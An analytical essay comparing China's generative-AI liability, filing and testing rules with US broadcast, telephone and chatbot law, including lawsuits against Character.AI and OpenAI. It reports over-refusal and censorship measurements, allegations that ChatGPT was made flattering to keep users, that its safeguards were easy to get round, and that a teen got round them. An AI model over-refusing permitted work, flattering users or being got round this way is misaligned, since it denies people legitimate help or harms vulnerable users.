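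## China's chatbot rules: providers answerable for every answer

China comes closer than any other country to treating a chatbot company as the FCC treats a station. Since 15 August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has been legally responsible for what its model writes, and a service that could sway public opinion must register with the state before it launches. The same rules forbid political speech that American and British stations air every day. China is therefore a useful precedent only if we can separate the effects of the responsibility from the effects of the censorship.

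### A content producer's responsibility

Seven government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services in July 2023. Article 9 makes providers responsible "as the producers of online information content", according to the English text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). A website that hosts other people's posts can argue that somebody else wrote them, but a Chinese chatbot company cannot make that argument about its answers, whatever the user typed. Its position is much like that of an American broadcast licensee whose guest swears on air.

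Article 4 bans content including obscenity, violence, ethnic hatred, terrorism and harmful falsehoods, as well as incitement to overthrow the socialist system, separatism and "harming the nation's image". The last category is vague, and neither the FCC nor Ofcom has a comparable rule.

When a provider discovers illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating or transmitting the content, remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. Retraining has no equivalent in broadcasting, since a network can stop booking a performer but cannot retrain one. Penalties come from other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes set no penalty, regulators can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.

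These rules are less strict than they first appear, because although Article 9 does not mention fault, the duties in Article 14 begin only when the provider discovers a problem. Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, notes that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes on who is liable for harm done by AI. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion, its first guidance on such disputes according to MLex's *China top court issues first AI dispute guidelines, leaves copyright questions open* (2026). Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that providers of chatbots and other software are liable for harm only if they are at fault. A citizen who sues therefore faces a fault requirement that the Interim Measures do not set for the regulator.

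Regulators' discretion matters more to a provider than the exact wording of the rules. In 2004, CBS could look up the maximum fine for a station, whereas a Chinese provider cannot predict whether one bad answer will bring a telephone call, a public rebuke or the closure of its service, so it has to plan for closure.

### Filing, and the test before launch

Under Article 17, services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. Although the law calls this a filing, it works as a permit, much like the licences some Western politicians have proposed for AI. The CAC counted 238 services that completed the process in 2024. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, puts the total at 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025.

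The CAC also checks services after launch. Between April and July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". Its public summary, quoted in Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, credits the security company 360 and another firm with blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content more accurately. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* reports that enforcement intensified this year, driven by rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular industries.

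A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, sets out how a provider should test its service. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the whole procedure. An appendix lists 31 risks, including subversion, age discrimination and leaked trade secrets. The provider writes its own test questions, updates them at least once a month, and draws a random sample for each test.

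| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% pass |
| Does the model refuse what it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does the model answer what it should answer? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The provider also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update every week. The standard's figures match those in the February 2024 technical document on which it builds, and the 2026 companion rules do not appear to have changed them. The main text requires the 90% pass rate, but the question bank sizes and the two refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference". The standard is only recommended, but it is meant to support the filing process, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to launch. CSET doubts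 that the authorities can enforce the most demanding parts in such a competitive industry.

The 90% applies to the model's raw output, before any filter has touched it. Suppose a chatbot answers ten million questions a day, and one question in 1,000 is as provocative as those in the test. A model that only just passes would then write

10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1,000

forbidden answers a day. The Interim Measures do not excuse a provider because its model passed the test, whereas a company that follows Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met its duties under the Online Safety Act. A Chinese provider therefore needs a second line of control, and the standard points the same way by requiring staff to monitor the service in numbers that suit its size.

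The limit on wrongful refusals is the most original part of the test. The FCC accepted some self-censorship by broadcasters and never measured it. The Chinese standard requires the model to answer every question that is not obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to draw out illegal content. The bank of questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", which are subjects that a cautious company would avoid. But the provider chooses the questions and can choose easy ones. The test also counts only the model's own refusals, not those of a filter added afterwards, so a service could pass and still block far more than 5% of the questions it should answer.

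### Companion chatbots

Testing single answers cannot detect whether a user is growing dependent on a chatbot that never breaks a content rule. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other departments issued separate rules, effective 15 July, for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules cover AI companions and virtual relationships but not customer service, and give minors and elderly users extra protection, according to a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think-tank, described the draft rules as a significant expansion from content control to wider social risks.

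A commentary from the University of Cologne sets out providers' main duties. They must warn users who show signs of overreliance or addiction, for example with a pop-up window. They must send a reminder to anyone who has used the service for more than two hours without a break, and they may not prolong a conversation to stop a user from leaving. They must also assess the service's security at launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

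Several large companies responded by removing features. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen both withdrew user-created characters (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). According to China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026), Qwen closed them on 10 July and Doubao on 15 July, and Doubao's users were to lose access to the related data in October. Tencent had removed a similar feature in June, and users protested over lost chat histories. Doubao cited only product adjustments, but the dates leave little doubt about the cause. The companies could have kept the characters and met the new duties, but they would then have been responsible for personalities written by huge numbers of users. Like the 65 ABC affiliates that dropped "Saving Private Ryan", they seem to have judged that a lawful offering was not worth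 the risk.

### Answers that disappear

DeepSeek's chatbot may display an answer to a sensitive question and then replace it with a short message saying that the topic is out of scope. This retraction follows from the release-then-check design that some Western cloud services also offer.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured censorship on five services. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls and put each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, their software entered all 240 versions into each service five times, in a new chat each time. It recorded the text on the screen and decoded the traffic between the company's server and the browser. Comparing the two showed which text the server had sent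 that later disappeared from the screen or never appeared there.

The services stopped a question or its answer at up to three stages: when the user sent the question, after a web search, and while the model was writing.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | What the user saw when a filter stopped an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Only the start, sometimes a word or two |
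| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Sometimes the growing answer, then an error message |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Sometimes the growing answer, then an error message |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Sometimes the growing answer, then a content warning |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Most of the answer, then an apology |

These percentages come from questions chosen to provoke the filters, so they do not measure how often an ordinary user has an answer blocked. The services have also changed since March 2025. Still, five companies under the same law blocked between 6% and 78% of the same questions.

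A filter that read the question gave nearly the same result every time, but filters that read the answer were less consistent. Of the 349 questions that lost an answer to these filters, only 29 lost it in all five attempts. This is probably because a model words its answer differently each time, while the filter reacts to particular words. In the clearest example, DeepSeek's filter regularly removed the answer to "Who is the leader of China?" because it contained the name Xi Jinping. In one exchange with Qwen, the server sent two accurate sentences naming Xi as president, but the screen showed a warning about inappropriate content instead.

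The filters often removed answers late. On DeepSeek and Qwen, withdrawn answers were on average almost as long as ordinary ones. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and the filter removes an answer at the end, someone reading at an ordinary pace has read only about a tenth of it. But nearly the whole text has already reached the user's computer, and a user who takes a screenshot before the removal keeps all of it.

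The rule is severe, but Chinese companies have not adopted the safest design. They let users see some forbidden text even though they have much to lose and could prevent most of it by holding back each sentence. Article 14 may explain why. Under that article, removal is a proper response to illegal content, so a provider that withdraws an answer within seconds has complied. Under the FCC's rules, the offence is the broadcast itself, and no later edit cures it. Chinese companies also compete on speed, with each other and with foreign services.

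### What a retraction shows the user

An audience that hears a bleep knows the broadcaster removed a word and can often guess which. Viewers at home don't know about a silent cut, such as the BBC's removal of "Free Palestine" from a BAFTA speech, unless someone who was in the hall tells them. A retracted chatbot answer reveals more than either. The user sees what the model wrote and that the company overruled it, and can often tell roughly which sentence was the cause. The user also learns that the model could answer, which an ordinary refusal conceals.

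However, the user does not learn why an answer disappeared. The same message appears whether the answer was false, illegal or embarrassing, so someone who sees an accurate sentence disappear could reasonably conclude that it was wrong. A provider that retracts answers should at least tell users whether it removed an answer as false or as prohibited.

Retracting an answer works much better against some harms than others. It is reasonably good at stopping a libel from spreading, because few people will copy the text in the seconds before it disappears. It does little about a slur, since the user has already read it. It may be counterproductive for political censorship because, like a bleep, it draws attention to what it removes. Baidu-Chat and Qwen sometimes displayed a warning and left the answer in place, as BBC staff did with Bob Vylan's set at Glastonbury.

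### What the model declines by itself

Filters remove text the model has already written, but much of the suppression happens earlier. DeepSeek's R1 model displays its reasoning before its answer, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two for the 99 most heavily censored topics. For nearly every topic, the reasoning contained more of the sensitive terms than the answer did. Some gap is expected, because a model usually restates the question while reasoning, but omission on this scale suggests that the model learned in training what to leave out.

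*R1dacted* (2025) looked for the same behaviour in DeepSeek's models, using 10,030 questions that tend to trigger it in R1. An earlier DeepSeek model, V3, openly refused only 48 of them (0.5%). It replied to 27 times as many, 1,296 (12.9%), with stock phrases favourable to China that looked like answers but did not answer the question.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five foreign models, through the companies' programming interfaces or directly, and repeated each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The foreign models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate, against 6% to 10% for the foreign models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel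 Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A user with no other source would have no reason to doubt that answer, which makes it more misleading than a retraction.

A model trained on censored text may be less likely to reflect the views that censors removed, as Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) point out in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*. The national standard adds to this effect by barring any training source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". A model could therefore know little about a protest even if its provider switched off every filter.

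### Separating the liability from the list

Pan and Xu tried to find out whether regulation explains the refusals. Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models, which suggests that the language of the training text isn't the main cause. The gap also shrank greatly on the 30 less sensitive questions, whereas weaker technology should have made Chinese models do badly on those too. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model that predates the Interim Measures, refused least. Pan and Xu note that none of this proves causation, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness.

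Companies can also overblock without any such law. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, tested ten models from six companies. Testers in Australia sent the models identical political requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and five with permissive ones. American models sometimes behaved as though the restrictive countries' laws applied to users elsewhere.

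A simple model of a provider's decision helps to separate the two causes in China. Let p be the probability that the authorities would treat an answer as illegal, L the cost to the provider of releasing an illegal answer, and c the cost of blocking a lawful one. A provider that wants to keep its losses down blocks the answer when

p × L > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c ÷ (L + c).

The list of banned content largely determines p, the chance that an answer is illegal, and the liability rule determines L, the provider's loss from an illegal answer. If that loss is 999 times the loss from blocking a legal answer, the provider blocks any answer with more than a 0.1% chance of being illegal. If a fault-based rule held a careful provider liable for only one in ten illegal answers, the threshold would rise to about 1%.

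A question about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 has a p close to 1 in China, so the provider would block the answer under either rule. Four of the five services stopped that question before the model could reply. A milder liability rule would not restore this answer, because the loss comes from the list. The name of China's leader is lawful, and its p might be 0.5%, so a provider would block it under the harsher rule and release it under the milder one. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong stand nearby. Refusals like these come mostly from the liability, though vague prohibitions, such as the one on harming the nation's image, make them worse by raising p for almost any sentence about the country.

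The same reasoning applies to a country that copied the liability rule but banned only a short, conventional list of content, such as child sexual abuse images and instructions for making weapons. Providers would allow most political speech but refuse many ordinary chemistry questions.

Responsibility has, however, clearly made Chinese companies build controls before launch and maintain them afterwards. Their question banks, weekly keyword updates, monitoring staff and filters at several stages go beyond what most Western regulators have asked for. The effect of these controls is harder to judge, because the studies above count lost political answers and none measures how much obscene or discriminatory output the controls stop. Ablove and colleagues also found that the services relied on dated blocking methods. A filter that removes the head of state's name is cautious, but it does little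 to distinguish lawful text from unlawful.

A regulator elsewhere could adopt the test for wrongful refusals without the rest of China's rules. It would need to write the questions itself, keep them secret until the test, and ask them of the finished service with every filter running. At the Chinese limit of 5%, a service could wrongly refuse at most 15 of 300 questions. A provider that also faced a penalty for harmful answers would have a reason to make its filter more accurate, since making it more cautious would not be enough to satisfy the regulator.

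## Telephone sex lines and chatbots: speech that the user asks for

Unlike China's internet regulator, no American agency holds a chatbot company responsible for every answer its chatbot gives. In Pacifica, the Supreme Court allowed the FCC's indecency rules because radio reaches people at home without their asking for it and children can easily hear it. A chatbot replies to someone who has opened an app and typed a question, which is more like placing a telephone call. Eleven years after Pacifica, the Court ruled against the government in a case about telephone sex lines.

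### Sable and the ban on "dial-a-porn"

Sable Communications, a Los Angeles company, began selling recorded sexual messages by telephone in 1983. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sable Communications of California, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989) describes the business. Messages typically lasted 30 seconds to two minutes, and up to 50,000 people an hour could hear one by calling a single number. The telephone company, Pacific Bell, collected callers' fees and shared them with Sable.

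Congress at first tried only to keep children out. A 1983 law made it a crime to provide such messages to anyone under 18, and told the FCC to write rules that companies could follow to be safe from prosecution. The agency needed three attempts:

1. A company could operate only from 9 p.m. to 8 a.m. Eastern time, or take payment by credit card before playing the message. A federal appeals court set aside the hours because they shut out adults in the daytime and did nothing about a child who called at night.
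2. In 1985 the FCC replaced the hours with access codes, which a company would post to applicants after checking that they were adults. The court rejected the new rules because the agency had not properly considered equipment that blocks numbers on the customer's own line.
3. In 1987 the FCC added scrambled messages, which only adults could buy the device to unscramble. The court accepted this version in January 1988.

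Three months later Congress banned indecent commercial messages for everyone, adults included. In June 1989 the Supreme Court struck down that ban without dissent. Justice Byron White wrote that callers have to take steps to hear the messages, because "Placing a telephone call is not the same as turning on a radio". The government may protect children, but only by the least restrictive means, and Congress had no evidence that payment cards, codes and scrambling would fail. White called the ban an attempt to "burn the house to roast the pig", a phrase from a 1957 case about books.

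The Court upheld the ban on obscene messages by six votes to three. Obscenity depends partly on local standards, and White held that if Sable wanted to play different messages in different places, it would have to pay to find out where its callers lived. A chatbot company that allows explicit content could face the same burden.

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but pointed out that it rested on a value judgment about how many children could reach the messages before the risk became unacceptable. He thought a legislature could reasonably demand more protection for children when the material was more explicit. He added that the ruling did not require telephone companies to carry such messages. AI providers are likewise free to block lawful content they don't want to supply.

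Congress tried again within months. According to a ruling reproduced by Justia, its new law relied on "reverse blocking", which required telephone companies to block the sexual lines unless a subscriber asked for them. Two federal appeals courts upheld this arrangement in 1991. A chatbot that leaves sexual content off until a verified adult turns it on works the same way, and reverse blocking seems the easiest of the telephone rules to copy.

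The comparison has two weaknesses. Sable could review a two-minute recording once and know what 50,000 callers would hear, whereas a chatbot company does not see its chatbot's answers before users do. The telephone service also involved two companies, with Sable making the messages and Pacific Bell carrying them. An AI provider does both, and its responsibility for the words is closer to Sable's than to Pacific Bell's.

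### The internet and age checks

In Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union (1997), the Supreme Court refused to extend the broadcast rules to the internet. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 had made it a crime to send indecent messages to minors online or to display patently offensive material where minors could see it. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had also written Pacifica, found that internet users seldom come across such material by accident, since reaching it takes more deliberate steps than turning a dial. Websites also weren't scarce, as broadcast frequencies were. He noted that the FCC's order against Pacifica had concerned when a program aired and carried no punishment, while the 1996 law threatened people with prison regardless of the hour.

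The Court was also unconvinced in 1997 that most websites could check ages at a reasonable cost. But in Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton (2025), it voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas treated Sable and Reno as cases about outright bans, and held that a state may require proof of age because the requirement burdens adults only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied the stricter test from Sable.

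Paxton makes it much safer legally for a legislature to require age checks, but the Texas formula suits a website with a fixed stock of pages better than a chatbot. Suppose a general chatbot gives a billion answers a day and 2% of them are sexual. It delivers 20 million sexual answers a day but remains far below the one-third threshold. A small app devoted to romantic characters might exceed the threshold with a thousandth of the volume. The ruling concerned only sexual material, while most of the lawsuits against chatbot companies are about suicide, violence and delusion.

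### Pacifica's reasons in three conversations

Like Sable's callers, an adult who asks a chatbot for a sexual story has chosen to receive it, so the story does not intrude on the user. Unless the story were obscene, a legislature that banned it would be doing what the Court forbade in 1989.

The case is closer to broadcasting when a user asks for a recipe and gets a sexual reply. The user chose to open the app but not to receive sexual content, and White's reasoning depended on callers knowing roughly what they would hear. An app that messages its users first would be even closer to radio. But the reply reaches one person, who can close the window, so Pacifica's concern about intrusion applies only weakly. The remedy is also narrower than a ban, because an output filter that checks the request together with the answer can block unrequested sexual content and allow the same content when an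 adult asks for it. A station cannot do this for its listeners.

Pacifica's concern about children applies more strongly to a child's chatbot account than it did to radio. The father who complained in 1973 was in the car and heard the monologue himself, but a parent does not hear a typed conversation. Unlike a radio station, however, a provider can apply a stricter filter to one account without affecting other users. This removes the justification for limiting what adults see, as long as the company knows which accounts belong to children. A birth date is weak evidence of age because a child can invent one, and Florida makes this complaint about ChatGPT.

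### Garcia v. Character Technologies

American law on chatbot harm has developed mostly through private lawsuits. The best known began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets users talk with invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations, mainly with characters from "Game of Thrones". The company and its co-defendants, including Google, asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim.

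In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida quotes messages between a boy and a chatbot character, some of them sexual. In their last exchange, which was not sexual, the boy asked whether he could come home right then, and the character affectionately asked him to. A word list would not have caught that reply, which was dangerous because of the boy's age, his state of mind and what the two had discussed before.

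Judge Anne Conway made three rulings in May 2025 that matter for other chatbots:

- **Speech.** The company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a seller of beer had once been allowed to assert the rights of customers whom a law excluded. But it had not explained why words assembled by a language model are speech. It had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without showing how the two were alike. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".
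- **Product.** Ideas and words are not products under Florida law, but an app can be one. Garcia's product claims could proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app and not from what the characters expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of any way for users to exclude indecent content.
- **Duty and warning.** By releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control, so they owed a duty of care. The claim that they should have warned parents could also go ahead.

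Conway dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court closed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. The agreement also covered other families' suits. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). The case ended before a jury heard the evidence or an appeals court reviewed the order, so other judges may follow or ignore it.

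### Protected speech or defective product

Many earlier cases supported the company's lawyers. Courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed films, games and songs for a suicide or a killing, as *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American think-tank AEI, recounts. On this view, a chatbot's reply is speech, whoever or whatever composed it, because it consists of words that a reader finds meaning in. A court order changing what the characters may say would also limit what millions of other users could receive from them. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that Conway had got the question wrong. The free-speech group FIRE supported an immediate appeal, and its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) described AI as an integral tool for communication and for creating knowledge.

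Garcia's lawyers replied that her claims did not depend on the content of any message. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, they listed three missing features that they said were not themselves speech: age checks, monthly fees and a filter for obscene material. The list closely resembles the FCC's rules for dial-a-porn, under which a payment card or an access code kept children out without changing the message.

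The argument is strong for age checks and weaker for filters. A company can check ages without taking any view of what its characters say. But a jury cannot decide that a missing filter is a defect without deciding that some of the output should have been stopped, which is a judgment about content. The speech side is therefore right that a design claim can indirectly impose a rule that the legislature could not pass directly, but it overstates its case when it treats every design claim this way. Sable shows that whether speech is protected and whether access to it can be controlled are separate questions, since the Court protected the messages and approved of the controls on who could hear them. A company could be liable for offering output to a 14-year-old without any age check even if that output is protected speech.

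*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs false hope, or that such suits might eventually overwhelm the AI industry. Settlements make either outcome hard to foresee, because they pay the family without setting a standard for other companies.

### The suits against OpenAI

Families have made similar claims about ChatGPT, most of them in California's state courts. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards led to replies that deepened his delusions (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). A dosing schedule contains no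 forbidden word either, and it might be sensible advice for a different patient.

A widow claims in federal court that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 Florida State University shooting that killed her husband. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI answered that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

States also sued OpenAI in 2026: Florida in June, then Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia on 14 October, in separate suits in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the eight complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. They also allege that some of its safeguards are easy to get round, that it tested new models too little,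 and that it made ChatGPT flattering and human-sounding to keep people using it. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) shows how such a case avoids the question of forbidden content. Its negligence count alleges an unsafe design, inadequate testing and a failure to warn. Its consumer-protection counts also allege missing age checks, false claims of safety and reliability, and the collection of young children's data without parental consent. The complaint quotes many alarming answers, but as evidence that the product was dangerous and the advertising untrue. Florida also cites OpenAI's Model Spec as a reason why the company's non-profit parent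 belongs in the case, an argument that plaintiffs could not make against networks that kept their standards private.

Florida's statute allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. This is much easier to prove than the recklessness that an appeals court once wanted the FCC to show against CBS. The complaint says that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum would be

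20,000 × $10,000 = $200 million,

whereas the FCC's limit for a single continuing act of indecency was $3 million in 2006. A court may well count differently, and none of the nine states has yet proved its allegations at trial.

### Section 230

Section 230 gives website owners a defence that broadcasters never had. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so a social network is not liable for most of what its users post. Congress passed the section as part of the same 1996 law whose indecency provisions the Supreme Court struck down in Reno. The defendants in Garcia relied on the First Amendment instead, so Conway did not have to decide whether Section 230 covers a chatbot.

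The case for immunity is that a model only recombines text that other people wrote. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by Chatbot* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's reply that people also build their sentences from words they have encountered before, and they are still responsible for libel. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks that a company loses the protection if it takes part in creating the content, according to the magazine Reason. Legal experts quoted by Fortune (2025) distinguished a chatbot that quotes its sources, which may keep the immunity, from one that writes its own text, which probably does not. That seems the better reading. Section 230 protects companies that carry other people's speech, as Pacific Bell did in the telephone case, but a chatbot company usually supplies the speech itself, as Sable did.

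Lower courts have ruled only on related questions. A federal court in California held in 2024 that a platform that uses AI to moderate its users' posts keeps its immunity, as Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* explains, so an output filter on other people's content should not endanger that immunity. The same court has suggested that the immunity might not extend to advertisements that Meta's AI had helped to write. In March 2026, one of its judges let a case about such advertisements proceed and, on the same day, dismissed another that complained only that Meta's algorithm had spread the advertisements, according to Eric Goldman's blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026).

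Claims about design can avoid Section 230 as well as the First Amendment. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* reports that in April 2026 the state's highest court rejected Meta's immunity defence in a suit over Instagram features that allegedly encourage compulsive use by children. A month earlier, a California jury had found Meta and YouTube liable over similar features. Lawyers who sue chatbot companies therefore have two reasons to focus on age checks and warnings and say little about the chatbot's particular statements.

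### State laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws specifically for AI companions, which hold continuing personal conversations. Both laws require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services.

| | New York (in force since November 2025) | California (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
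| Reminder that the companion is an AI | At the start, and every three hours of continued use | If a reasonable person could be misled; every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Sexual content for known minors | No specific rule | Reasonable measures against explicit images and against urging a minor to take part in sexual conduct |
| Enforcement | State attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users may sue for $1,000 a violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater |

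Unlike the FCC's indecency rule, neither law punishes a company for a single bad sentence. California's comes closest to requiring an output filter, because it bars a company from running a companion chatbot without a procedure for preventing it from producing suicide and self-harm content. Like the FCC's rule on tower lights, it requires the company to keep a system in place. But because the California requirement singles out certain subjects, free-speech groups have an obvious ground to challenge it.

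### What a filter is worth in court

The usual claims treat an output filter quite differently.

| Claim | What the plaintiff alleges | How a filter affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | The product was unsafe as built | Leaving it out can itself be the defect |
| Negligence | The company took too little care over a foreseeable risk | Good evidence of care, if the company acted on what the filter found |
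| Failure to warn | The company knew of a risk and did not say so | No defence, and the filter's records may show what the company knew |
| Deceptive practice | The company promised safety that it did not deliver | Helps only if the filter works as advertised |

American judges sometimes describe negligence with a formula from a 1947 case about a drifting barge. A company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that a filter costs $20 million a year, including the value of the answers it wrongly blocks, and would prevent three serious injuries worth $10 million each year apiece. Omitting it is careless because it would prevent $30 million in harm. If a second filter also costs $20 million a year but would prevent only one more injury every two years, it saves $5 million a year, and the company may reasonably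 do without it. Juries rarely calculate like this, especially when a child has died. But the formula explains why an unfiltered chatbot is hard to defend when cloud services already sell filters.

Installing a filter and ignoring what it flags may be worse than either. In Raine v. OpenAI, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 with more than 90% confidence, and that nobody had stepped in. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got round its protections. Whatever a jury decides, a company that detects danger needs a rule for what happens next, such as ending the conversation or calling in a person. The BBC's staff had no such rule at Glastonbury.

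Florida's "should have known" test, like the one Judge Scirica favoured in the CBS case, leaves a company little to gain from not monitoring. But monitoring still creates a record that plaintiffs' lawyers can use, and a legislature could bar them from using it against a company that promptly acted on what it found.

Filters do little about the dependence that China's companion rules address. Plaintiffs in several of the suits complain of months of flattering, intimate conversation. Time limits, reminders and making the chatbot seem less human would deal with that complaint more directly.

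The suits also push companies only toward blocking more, because families sue over answers that a filter missed and hardly anybody sues over an answer that it wrongly blocked. The FCC at least had to defend its indecency rules against broadcasters who argued for the audience's right to hear. When a grieving family settles with a chatbot company, nobody represents the other users, and the easiest promise for the company to make is to block more.

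## ABC's licences and proposals to license AI

Several proposals since 2023 would require the makers of powerful AI models to hold a government licence, as broadcast stations do. A licence gives officials leverage that lawsuits do not, because a company that needs their consent to operate has a reason to please them in everything it does. The television network ABC, which Disney owns, has been under this kind of pressure for more than a year without the regulator ruling on a programme.

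### From a monologue to eight licences

In a monologue in September 2025, the ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel accused President Trump's supporters of trying to score political points from the murder of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, called the monologue a "concerted effort to lie to the American people", according to comments to the agency from the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group. On 17 September Carr warned that "we can do this the easy way or the hard way", and said that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be more work for the FCC. ABC quotes the warning in its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), a brief from the lawsuit it later filed.

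Within hours Nexstar, which owns dozens of ABC affiliates, said it would stop showing the programme, and ABC suspended it. Sinclair, another large station owner, also dropped it. ABC brought Kimmel back on 23 September, and both owners resumed showing the programme three days later. Carr attributed the suspension to poor ratings. The FCC had issued no order that ABC could appeal.

On 23 April 2026 Kimmel made a joke about the president and the first lady. On 27 April Trump called for ABC to fire him. The next day an FCC official directed all eight stations that ABC owns to apply within 30 days to renew their licences, which were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. The FCC's three-paragraph *Order* (2026) cites an investigation into unlawful discrimination at Disney, and adds that early renewal would let the agency check "more broadly" whether ABC was serving the public interest. According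 to ABC, the FCC had not called in a licence early for more than fifty years, except for an order to a smaller company the day before.

ABC filed under protest on 28 May. Hours earlier, the FCC had published a notice reminding all broadcasters of their public interest obligations, which include keeping public files, giving rival candidates equal airtime, and avoiding hoaxes, indecency and distorted news. CNN (2026) reported that Carr promised "appropriate actions to ensure compliance", while Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, told stations to "stiffen their spine". Although the duties were old, the timing of the notice was new, as was the suggestion that the agency might enforce a public interest standard that nobody has ever defined well.

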